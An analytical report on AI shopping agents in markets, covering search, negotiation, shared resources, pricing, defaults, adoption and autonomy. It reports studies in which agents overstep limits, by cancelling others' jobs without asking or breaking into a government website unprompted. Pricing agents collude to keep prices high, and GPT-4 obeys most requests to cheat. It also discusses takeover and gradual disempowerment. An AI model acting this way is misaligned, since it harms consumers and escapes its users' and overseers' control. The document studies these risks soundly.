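Better matching of shoppers to products can itself raise prices. A shopper who thinks five washing machines are much the same will buy the cheapest. If an agent finds that only one fits under the worktop and runs quietly enough, the shopper gets a better machine, but its seller has less reason to offer a discount.

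### What one search leaves for the next buyer

People also learn from earlier customers. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to this shared knowledge when agents do the searching. Buyers arrive one after another, each looking for, say, a caterer. A caterer suits a buyer only if it passes a series of checks, such as being free that day, accommodating an allergy and cooking well. The buyer can spend time or money on some checks beforehand, and learns the results of the rest at the party. The market records the results and shows them to later buyers.

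In the simplest version, a single enquiry covers all the checks made beforehand. The best strategy is to give each caterer a score:

score = Vq − P − c/π

Here V is what a suitable caterer is worth to the buyer, P is the price and c is the cost of an enquiry. The market's records provide estimates of π, the chance that the caterer passes the enquiry, and q, the chance that a caterer who passes also does well on the day. The buyer ignores caterers whose score is zero or less, contacts the rest from the highest score down and hires the first who passes.

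Suppose V is £1,000, P is £700, q is 90%, π is 50% and an enquiry takes £20 worth of time. The score is 900 − 700 − 40, or £160. If the caterer then fails several enquiries through bad luck, the estimate of π might drop to 10%, which would reduce the score to zero. Unless some buyer values catering more highly, nobody would contact the caterer again or find out that the estimate was wrong. With an agent that makes enquiries for £2, the score would start at £196 and fall only to £180 after the same bad luck. Buyers would give up only if the estimate dropped to 1%. Lucier and colleagues prove that, if prices are fixed and the checks stay the same, cheaper search never makes buyers worse off in the long run and can keep them from giving up on good sellers.

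The result changes when agents also ask about more things. Suppose buyers used to ask only whether a caterer was available, and their agents now ask about allergies as well. If the market records only "failed", later buyers can't tell whether the caterer was busy or couldn't cook without nuts, so they may wrongly give up on one that is nearly always available. Lucier and colleagues show that this can leave later buyers worse off, and that recording the result of each check prevents the problem in this version of the model.

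The researchers also simulated 15 sellers, five checks and 5,000 buyers. When agents made all five checks beforehand, buyers were still considering an average of 13.3 sellers at the end if every result was visible to the market, but only 6.7 if just pass or fail was visible. Even in the second case, buyers did better on average when agents checked more, because they avoided so many bad purchases, although the loss of sellers reduced the benefit.

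If sellers can change their prices, more thorough checks can hurt buyers even when the market records everything. Fewer sellers pass, so those that do have fewer rivals and can charge more. The model also assumes that agents are loyal and report honestly. An agent that kept its conversations private would serve its own user just as well but leave the next buyer with nothing to learn from. A platform could share only how often each seller passed each check, without publishing the conversations.

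### When agents know too much about each other

Revealing a buyer's limit usually helps the seller. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) asked whether sharing such information helps or harms the two sides together. They tested ten AI models, with copies of the same model on every side, and told each agent to maximize its own gain. At the lowest level of information, agents knew only their own values. At the middle level, they also knew how others ranked the goods, or which buyers had the highest values and which sellers had the highest costs. At the highest level, they knew every exact figure.

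In one test, two agents swapped quantities of two goods. In another, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time, and a trade went ahead only if the buyer's offer was at least the seller's price. The table shows how much of the greatest possible total gain they achieved:

| Test | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
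| Swap | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Swap | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction losses occurred because agents on both sides tried to take too much of the gain from a sale. If a bicycle is worth $20 to its owner and $80 to a buyer, selling it creates a gain of $60. But a buyer's agent given the $20 figure might offer $25, while a seller's agent given the $80 figure might ask for $75. No sale takes place, and the $60 is lost. When agents on both sides had only a ranking, they tended to name prices closer to their own side's value.

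In the swaps, some models used exact values to demand a larger share of a smaller total. With GPT-6 Sol, when one side had more room to do this, full information raised that side's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and cut the other side's by 22.5. Weaker traders such as GPT-6 Luna had been missing good swaps, and exact values helped them more than the larger demands hurt.

Exact values also helped more in complicated deals. When there were ten goods instead of two, exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for the other. A mediator that knew everything and proposed a deal to both sides came close to the best possible result. People might do better to give their limits to a neutral mediator they can trust than to each other's agents. But the values in these games were exact and known, and a real buyer often can't say exactly how much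 a bookcase is worth to them.

### Separate agents, one shared resource

Agents can also interfere with each other when their users aren't in conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group with separate agents for each person. The groups shared a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a clinic's calendar, or a group booking such as a food order. Separate agents that could message each other did worse overall than the single agent in all four settings.

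The gap was largest with the computing budget, which was too small for everyone's jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30%, or 7% if they couldn't communicate. Many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, which Opus 5 never did.

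In the group bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. The person's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent that placed the order had often not read the message yet. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 bookings, 45.5% succeeded. That rose to 73.1% when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

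Other fixes worked just as well. At the clinic, three clearer instructions raised the score of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. A lead agent helped with the computing budget. A clinic can give such instructions, but a hundred strangers whose agents are trying to buy the same concert tickets have no manager to give them. They also may not want to share a single agent, since it would have to decide whose wishes come first.

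*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares such cases to a tragedy of the commons, in which people each use a shared resource sensibly but together ruin it for everyone. An agent that holds back only leaves more for the others. People have long protected such resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas (such as a cap on tickets per customer) and penalties that grow with each offence.

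Copies of the same model worsen crowding because they tend to make the same choice. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that managed jobs on a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The same habit can also leave a resource underused. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that got the same traffic warning reacted alike, and in one mixed group their journeys averaged 80 minutes while the people's averaged 44. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that giving each of nine agents a different random number, instead of the same one, led them to spread out and complete more jobs. Developers could build in something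 similar, so that a million users' agents don't all choose the 8 a.m. delivery slot.

### Pricing agents that stop competing

Sellers' agents can harm buyers by cooperating with each other. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product at the same cost to each, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices don't prove collusion, since strong competition also leads to equal prices, but competitive prices should be close to cost.

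High prices are easier to sustain when agents can quickly match a rival's price cut. Suppose three shops buy kettles for £10, sell them for £15 and have 100 customers each, so each makes £500. A shop that cuts its price to £14 could win all 300 customers and make £1,200. But if its rivals' agents match the cut within seconds, it keeps only its own 100 customers and makes £400. If every shop expects this, none has a reason to cut its price first.

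Competition authorities hold companies responsible for agreements their software makes. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's direction, so the firm can't avoid liability by blaming it. American authorities have taken the same view, and in 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. The case was settled. The private channel in Anthropic's experiment would therefore be an easy case. The public list is much harder, because neither American nor EU law generally stops a firm from watching its rivals' prices and deciding to follow them. If agents can keep prices high without agreeing to, there won't be the usual evidence of a cartel, such as messages between competitors.

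### Who gets the better agent

Project Deal assigned its models at random, so its price differences show how much a weaker agent costs its user but not who would end up with one. That would probably depend partly on income. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that providers may offer a limited free agent and a better paid one, and that prices could rise with the computing power a task needs. Freelancer.com included its AI letter-writing tool in a plan that cost $8.95 a month and allowed 100 applications. Free members could send six and didn't get the tool. Among members who had it, the weakest writers' letters improved most, so AI can reduce differences in skill even when access to it is unequal.

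Cheap, strong models would help most with tasks where an agent only has to be good enough. Almost any agent can add up a broadband bill, and paying for a better one won't change the total. Bargaining is different. When both sides in Project Deal had the stronger model, its advantage nearly disappeared, so people whose free agents improve won't get bigger discounts if the shop's agent has improved as much.

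Stronger models can also be harder to fool. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. A household with a weaker agent could lose more to a seller who lies than to one who bargains hard.

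Even if everyone had identical agents, people with savings would still be in a stronger position. A tenant who can pay for another fortnight in a hotel can reject a bad offer, but one without savings has to take the flat, however well the agent bargains.

### Cheating at one remove

Handing a task to a machine can also make people less honest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results, which paid one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. When people reported for themselves, 95% were honest. Others told a machine what to report, and their honesty depended on how they gave the instructions:

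| How people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Someone can get an agent to lie by turning a dial towards profit, without having to write an explicit instruction to lie such as "report a six when I roll a two".

The results were less worrying when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as they do with today's agents. About a quarter of instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share with written rules. Köbis and colleagues found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. Machines and human assistants differed more in how often they obeyed. GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests for complete cheating on the die rolls, while human assistants carried out 42%, even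 though the humans earned a bonus for following instructions. In a game about declaring income for tax, the rates were 61% and 26%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a message that forbade cheating in the specific task, but a provider would have to write a separate message for each kind of task, from tax returns to refund claims.

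The instruction "Get me as much money back as you can" is closer to the dial than to the written rule. A customer who would be embarrassed to tell a shop that a working kettle was faulty could give an agent that instruction and never read what it told the shop. If enough people did this, shops would ask for photographs or an inspection before paying any refund, and customers whose kettles had broken would wait longer for their money.

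## What would make delegation the default?

Agents placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders in 2026, so shopping is still far from the point where everyone has an agent. Better agents would raise that share. But people also do things because a product came set up that way, or because the alternatives have disappeared.

"Default" can mean three things. It can be what most people do, such as paying an energy bill by direct debit. It can be a preset, which is what a product does unless the user changes a setting. Or it can be what an institution assumes, as when a bank sends security codes by text message because it assumes every customer has a mobile phone.

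### How one kind of default leads to another

If most users of a shopping app turn on automatic reordering, the developer has a good reason to turn it on by default for new users. Once nearly every customer has an agent that can read renewal offers, a broadband company may send offers only to agents and close its phone line. Customers who never wanted an agent then need one, so agents become even more common.

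The process can also start with a preset that a few companies choose, as it did with automatic enrolment in the 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) cites a 1999 survey in which 7% of employers with a 401(k) plan enrolled their staff automatically. *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 40% of private industry workers are now in savings plans with automatic enrolment. A 2022 law requires it for most new 401(k) plans.

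Delegation isn't yet the default for shopping. Most people place their own orders, ChatGPT Wallet asks for approval before it pays, and most shops design their websites for people. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a preset that prevents an agent from starting a task without the user's permission. Delegation is closer to being the default in programming, where experienced users often let Claude Code approve its own actions.

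### How strongly a preset pulls

Madrian and Shea studied an American health care and insurance company that changed the default for its 401(k) retirement plan. Employees could contribute up to 15% of their salary, and after a year's service the company added 50 cents for each dollar they contributed, up to 6% of salary. Until April 1998, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or make a phone call, choose a contribution rate and pick from nine investment funds. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically, at 3% of salary in a low-risk money market fund. They could opt out, or change the rate or the fund, at any time.

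The researchers compared people hired in the year after the change with people hired in the year before it. The earlier group could join from April 1998, but they had to sign up themselves. After 3 to 15 months in the job, 37% of the earlier group had joined, compared with 86% of those the company had enrolled. Of the new employees, 61% had kept both the preset rate and the preset fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier employees had.

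The preset made some people save more and others save less. Among employees in the plan, the average contribution fell from 7.4% of salary to 4.4%. Across all employees, including those who contributed nothing, the average rose from about 2.7% to 3.8%. But without the preset, about 12% of the new employees would apparently have joined anyway and chosen a different rate, usually a higher one. Lower-paid employees were the most likely to keep the full preset. Of those earning less than $20,000 a year, 74% did, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000.

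Madrian and Shea give two explanations for this. People put off complicated decisions, and some took the preset as advice from the company.

The long-run effect on saving is smaller than these figures suggest, so a default can change what people sign up for much more than it changes their eventual outcomes. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimate that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6% of income in the long run, after accounting for employees changing jobs and withdrawing much of the money.

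### When the preset is a power to act

A default pension contribution is a single action fixed in advance. The company pays 3% of salary into a named fund, and the employee can see the deduction on every payslip. A default that lets an agent buy things establishes only that the agent will decide, and nobody can list beforehand everything it will buy. If an app is preset to let its agent spend £200 a month, a user who never opens the settings may first learn of a purchase when the parcel arrives.

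Users might also treat the £200 as a recommendation, as employees did with the 3% rate. That would be unwise if the company that set the amount earns a commission on every order.

Perhaps fewer than 61% would stay on such a preset, since an unwanted parcel is easier to notice than a low pension contribution. But people can't change a setting they don't know about. *Privacy Preference Controls* examined about 30 products and found that only 40% of their privacy settings and actions had a documented default. The figure was 19% where users had to ask the company to opt them out.

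OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install themselves, came with wide access by default. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of OpenClaw users' posts, recommends a narrow preset that users can widen, with a spending ceiling already in place. The ceiling should stop the agent rather than send an alert, which works only if the user is watching. The paper acknowledges having no evidence that a narrower preset would have prevented any particular incident.

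A developer could also have no preset and make users choose. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants picked "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for eight kinds of action. These included paying a necessary fee of under $40 for something they had asked for and buying an optional extra they hadn't. Most people could answer eight such questions in a couple of minutes. With eighty, many would probably put off answering, as employees did with their pension forms, or choose the same answer for every question.

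A single on-off switch is simpler, but it leaves some people out. In Caro-Burnett's model, the provider caps what an agent may do, and users decide whether to switch it on. Users who are less ready for this may not delegate at all. The people surveyed in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* distinguished between how much work the AI does, how far it leads and who has the final say. Someone who would never let an agent choose a flat might gladly let it do all the searching, if the app allowed that.

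### A tipping point

A preset can start people using agents, but whether they continue depends on what they get from it, and that depends partly on how many other people have one. Let n be the share of people with an agent. The benefit of having one is a + bn, where a is what the agent is worth if nobody else has one and b is how much it gains in value as everyone else gets one. The cost, in fees and attention, is k. People get an agent if:

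a + bn > k

Suppose an agent is worth £2 a month to its user when nobody else has one (a), up to £10 more as other people get them (b), and costs £5 a month (k). If 20% of people have an agent, it is worth £4, which is less than it costs, so users give it up until almost none are left. If 40% have one, it is worth £6, so more people join until everyone has one and it is worth £12. The tipping point is (k − a)/b, or 30%. At 15%, an agent can look like a failed product only because too few people use it.

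A cheaper or better agent lowers the tipping point. If k falls to £3, adoption needs to reach only 10% before it grows by itself, and if k falls below £2, it can grow from nothing. People's costs also differ. If a third of people find agents easy enough that their k is only £1, they will get one regardless of what others do. That takes adoption to 33%, past the tipping point, and everyone else follows. If only a quarter of people have a k that low, adoption stops at 25%.

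Expectations can also help make delegation the default. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, if people expect half the population to have an agent soon, they expect an agent to be worth £7 and may get one now. A company that believes the same forecast may close its phone line early, which helps make the forecast come true.

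### Where the extra value comes from

An agent can become more valuable as more people get one, because sellers start to cater for agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to offer agents a fast, data-rich connection alongside the ordinary pages for people. Building one makes little sense for a shop with ten agent customers but may make sense for a shop with 10,000. If the £10 comes from this, everyone gets £12 of benefit for £5, a gain of £7 a month.

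The £10 could also come from worse service for people without agents. Suppose companies close their phone lines and save their best offers for agents, so a person without one loses £10 a month in time and missed discounts. Everyone pays £5 a month for an agent that is worth only £2 more to them than the old arrangements. They are £3 a month worse off than before agents existed, but without an agent they would be £10 worse off. Adoption reaches 100% in both cases, so high adoption wouldn't show that agents had made people better off.

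If agents interfere with each other, b is negative. With a at £8 and b at −£10, an agent is worth exactly its £5 cost when 30% of people have one. Adoption settles at around 30% because more people get agents when the share is below that, and some give theirs up when it is above.

Crowding doesn't always stop adoption there. In the example of 100 tenants and 20 flats, the first tenant to get an agent raised their chance of an offer by about 37 percentage points. Once the other 99 have one, an agent adds only about 13 points, raising the last tenant's chance from about 5% to 18%. But those 13 points may be worth more than the agent costs, so all 100 tenants could end up with an agent even though nobody's chance is better than it was at the start.

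### Conditions for ink, broadband and a flat

The model treats all decisions alike, while the rule for acting without asking gives each its own threshold. The table compares five conditions that make people more likely to let an agent decide:

| Condition | Printer ink | Broadband contract | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A household can test it over a few dozen orders | Too few renewals to test at home, so it needs other users' records | Too few rentals to test, and mistakes are expensive |
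| Known preferences | A few, which are easy to write down | Mostly measurable, but people forget some | Many, and some appear only at the viewing |
| Recourse | Return the unopened cartridge | Usually 14 days to withdraw in the EU and UK; depends on the seller in the US | Little after signing, and moving again is expensive |
| Access | Many shops to choose from, though some block agents | Companies must let agents switch and cancel | Messages are easy, but someone has to visit |
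| Competitive pressure | Weak, since ink rarely runs out everywhere | Moderate, if the best offers go to customers who threaten to leave | Strong, since the fastest reply may get the flat |
| What people are likely to hand over | The whole purchase | Monitoring and switching, at first with approval | The search and the first messages |

Ordering ink meets every condition except competitive pressure, which it doesn't need because it is a chore. For broadband, recourse and access depend mostly on the law and the companies. The right to withdraw could make delegation spread sooner in Britain than in the United States, even if people in both countries use the same agent. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems, and consumer law could have a similar effect.

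Renting a flat is the most worrying case because it combines the strongest pressure to delegate with the decision agents are least ready to make. A tenant who insists on seeing each flat may lose it to someone whose agent can sign within a minute. Tenants might then delegate the final choice to avoid losing the flat, even if they don't trust the agent to choose well. Landlords could remove that pressure by holding each offer open for 24 hours, or a law could require them to.

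### Which markets change first

This order seems to conflict with the prediction by Shahidi and colleagues that agents will catch on first where people already hire human agents. They extend the prediction to markets where large platforms match people with each other, such as freelance work, dating, insurance and used cars. These markets have many possible partners, and comparing them takes a lot of work. Often one side also has much more experience, since most people buy a home perhaps once a decade while an estate agent handles sales every day. An AI agent that draws on millions of deals could give an ordinary buyer some of that experience.

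The prediction and the table are consistent if people let agents search before they let them choose. People may use agents to search for flats before they use them to order much ink, but they may let agents order ink without asking them long before they let agents sign a lease. Job seekers already use AI to apply in bulk, which fits the prediction, although few would let it accept an offer.

For buying a home, this prediction conflicts with their other one, that people will adopt agents sooner for decisions that involve fewer preferences. The two predictions agree for selling a home. They also agree for renewing car insurance, since comparison sites already exist and most of what matters fits on a form. If both predictions are right, people would fully delegate selling a home and renewing insurance well before buying a home.

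Companies may delegate to agents by default before their customers do. In early 2026 the CMA found in *Agentic AI and consumers* that businesses already used agents for customer service, refunds and software operations, where they could limit what an agent did and pass hard cases to staff. It expected the transition to happen in stages, and noted industry warnings that many agent projects might be delayed or cancelled. Many people will therefore deal with a company's agent before they have their own.

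### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that delegation should stop short of full autonomy. They rank systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the program displays the model's answer. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between fixed paths, decides how to use a tool, and plans a series of steps and decides when to stop. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond any limits its developer set.

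The researchers considered how each level of autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy made agents more helpful but also increased the risks to privacy, safety and security. They found many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit from full autonomy. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

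Their definition rules out less than the title suggests. An agent that buys ink every month without asking isn't fully autonomous by that definition if it can use only the search, basket and payment tools its developer gave it. How much harm an agent can do also depends on what it can access. A programming agent that writes and runs code on a copy of some files may be less dangerous than a much simpler agent with access to a bank account. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent connected to a bank account could empty it.

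Also, keeping a person in charge protects people only if that person can tell when something is wrong. The staff in 1980 could check a second warning system, but a shopper who approves an agent's purchase often has only the agent's own summary. Still, when the OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without being told to, it did something close to what Mitchell and colleagues feared.

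Supporters of full autonomy reply that such systems could make up for human error or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even a system that capable should remain under some human control. The benefits of full autonomy are hard to see for everyday purchases, because an agent can renew a broadband contract without being able to rewrite its own limits.

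### Will institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They see that delay as a reason to ask whether trials could be faster, and they object to preserving current arrangements for their own sake. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both changed the world.

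Much of the evidence on delegation fits this view. Agents can already fill a shopping basket and pay, but Amazon blocks them, banks ask the customer for a fingerprint, and few courts have decided who is liable for an agent's mistakes. Data entry also took decades to change.

But institutions can move fast when a change saves them money. A broadband company could close a call centre within months because that cuts its costs, but it may take years to let customers' agents cancel contracts, because that loses it revenue. Slow institutions may delay the parts of delegation that help customers for longer than the parts that help companies. People can adopt some agents without waiting for any institution, though, as programmers did and as shoppers do when their agents fill in ordinary web forms.

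### Could competition remove the choice?

Kulveit and colleagues make a more pessimistic argument, known as gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could lose influence without a sudden AI takeover, simply because machines become the more competitive choice for one task after another. A company that waits for a manager's approval loses business to one that lets software decide, so it stops waiting. The tenant who has to let an agent sign a lease within a minute is under a small version of this pressure. As this happens across the economy, culture and government, institutions depend less on people and gradually stop serving them.

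Jedlička objects that the argument includes the feedback that speeds up the process but omits the feedback that slows it down, which comes from people noticing what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through. There are already some signs of resistance, such as the job candidates who abandon applications that include an AI interview.

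*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that even if AI systems earned large incomes, governments could tax more than half of that money and give it to people, who would still control what gets made. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with most of the power. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts even that, because companies can copy good AI models cheaply, and expects ownership to be widespread.

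For personal agents, the concern about a few powerful people is more pressing. A household whose agent favours its provider's partners loses influence to that provider and its owners, not to machines in general. Cheap models would help households only if shops accepted agents from small providers as readily as those from large ones. Jedlička's objection also depends on timing. Customers can boycott a company's agent while the company still answers the phone, but they have much less power once every company in the market has closed its phone line.

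### What keeps refusal possible

People can refuse an agent only if they can reach companies without one. In the earlier example, people paid £5 for an agent worth £2 because going without one cost them £10. If a rule kept the phone lines open and so limited that cost to at most £2, an agent would be worth at most £4 and nobody would have to buy one to avoid a loss.

Human customer service gets more expensive per user as fewer people use it. If a company with a million customers spends £2 million a year on its phone line, that is £2 per customer, but £40 per caller if only 50,000 still ring. The company will be tempted to charge those callers or make them wait, and a two-hour queue is almost as bad as no phone line. A useful rule would limit waiting times and extra charges, and would require staff who can change a contract. EU data protection law already restricts some important decisions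 that companies make about people entirely by computer, and often lets the person ask a human to step in, but it doesn't give anyone a general right to be a customer without using software.

People who use an agent need to be able to take back its permission. If a wallet holds a signed mandate for 12 monthly payments, the wallet has to cancel that mandate when the user switches the agent off in an app. Permission could also expire after a year unless the user renews it, which would protect people who forget about the agent. To avoid leaving a forgetful user without car insurance, the agent could then go back to asking before each action instead of stopping altogether. *Privacy Preference Controls* suggests something similar for when the user isn't available, with the agent either referring the decision to the user or declining the task.

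Refusing also takes some skill. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) lists deskilling among the effects of relying too much on AI chatbots, and the CMA wants agents to have prompts and overrides so that people can still step in. Practice would help, but people also need basic information. If an agent opened a broadband account with its own email address and password, its user may not be able to log in. An agent could keep an up-to-date list of its user's contracts, renewal dates, account numbers and phone numbers in a file that the user can print or open without the agent.
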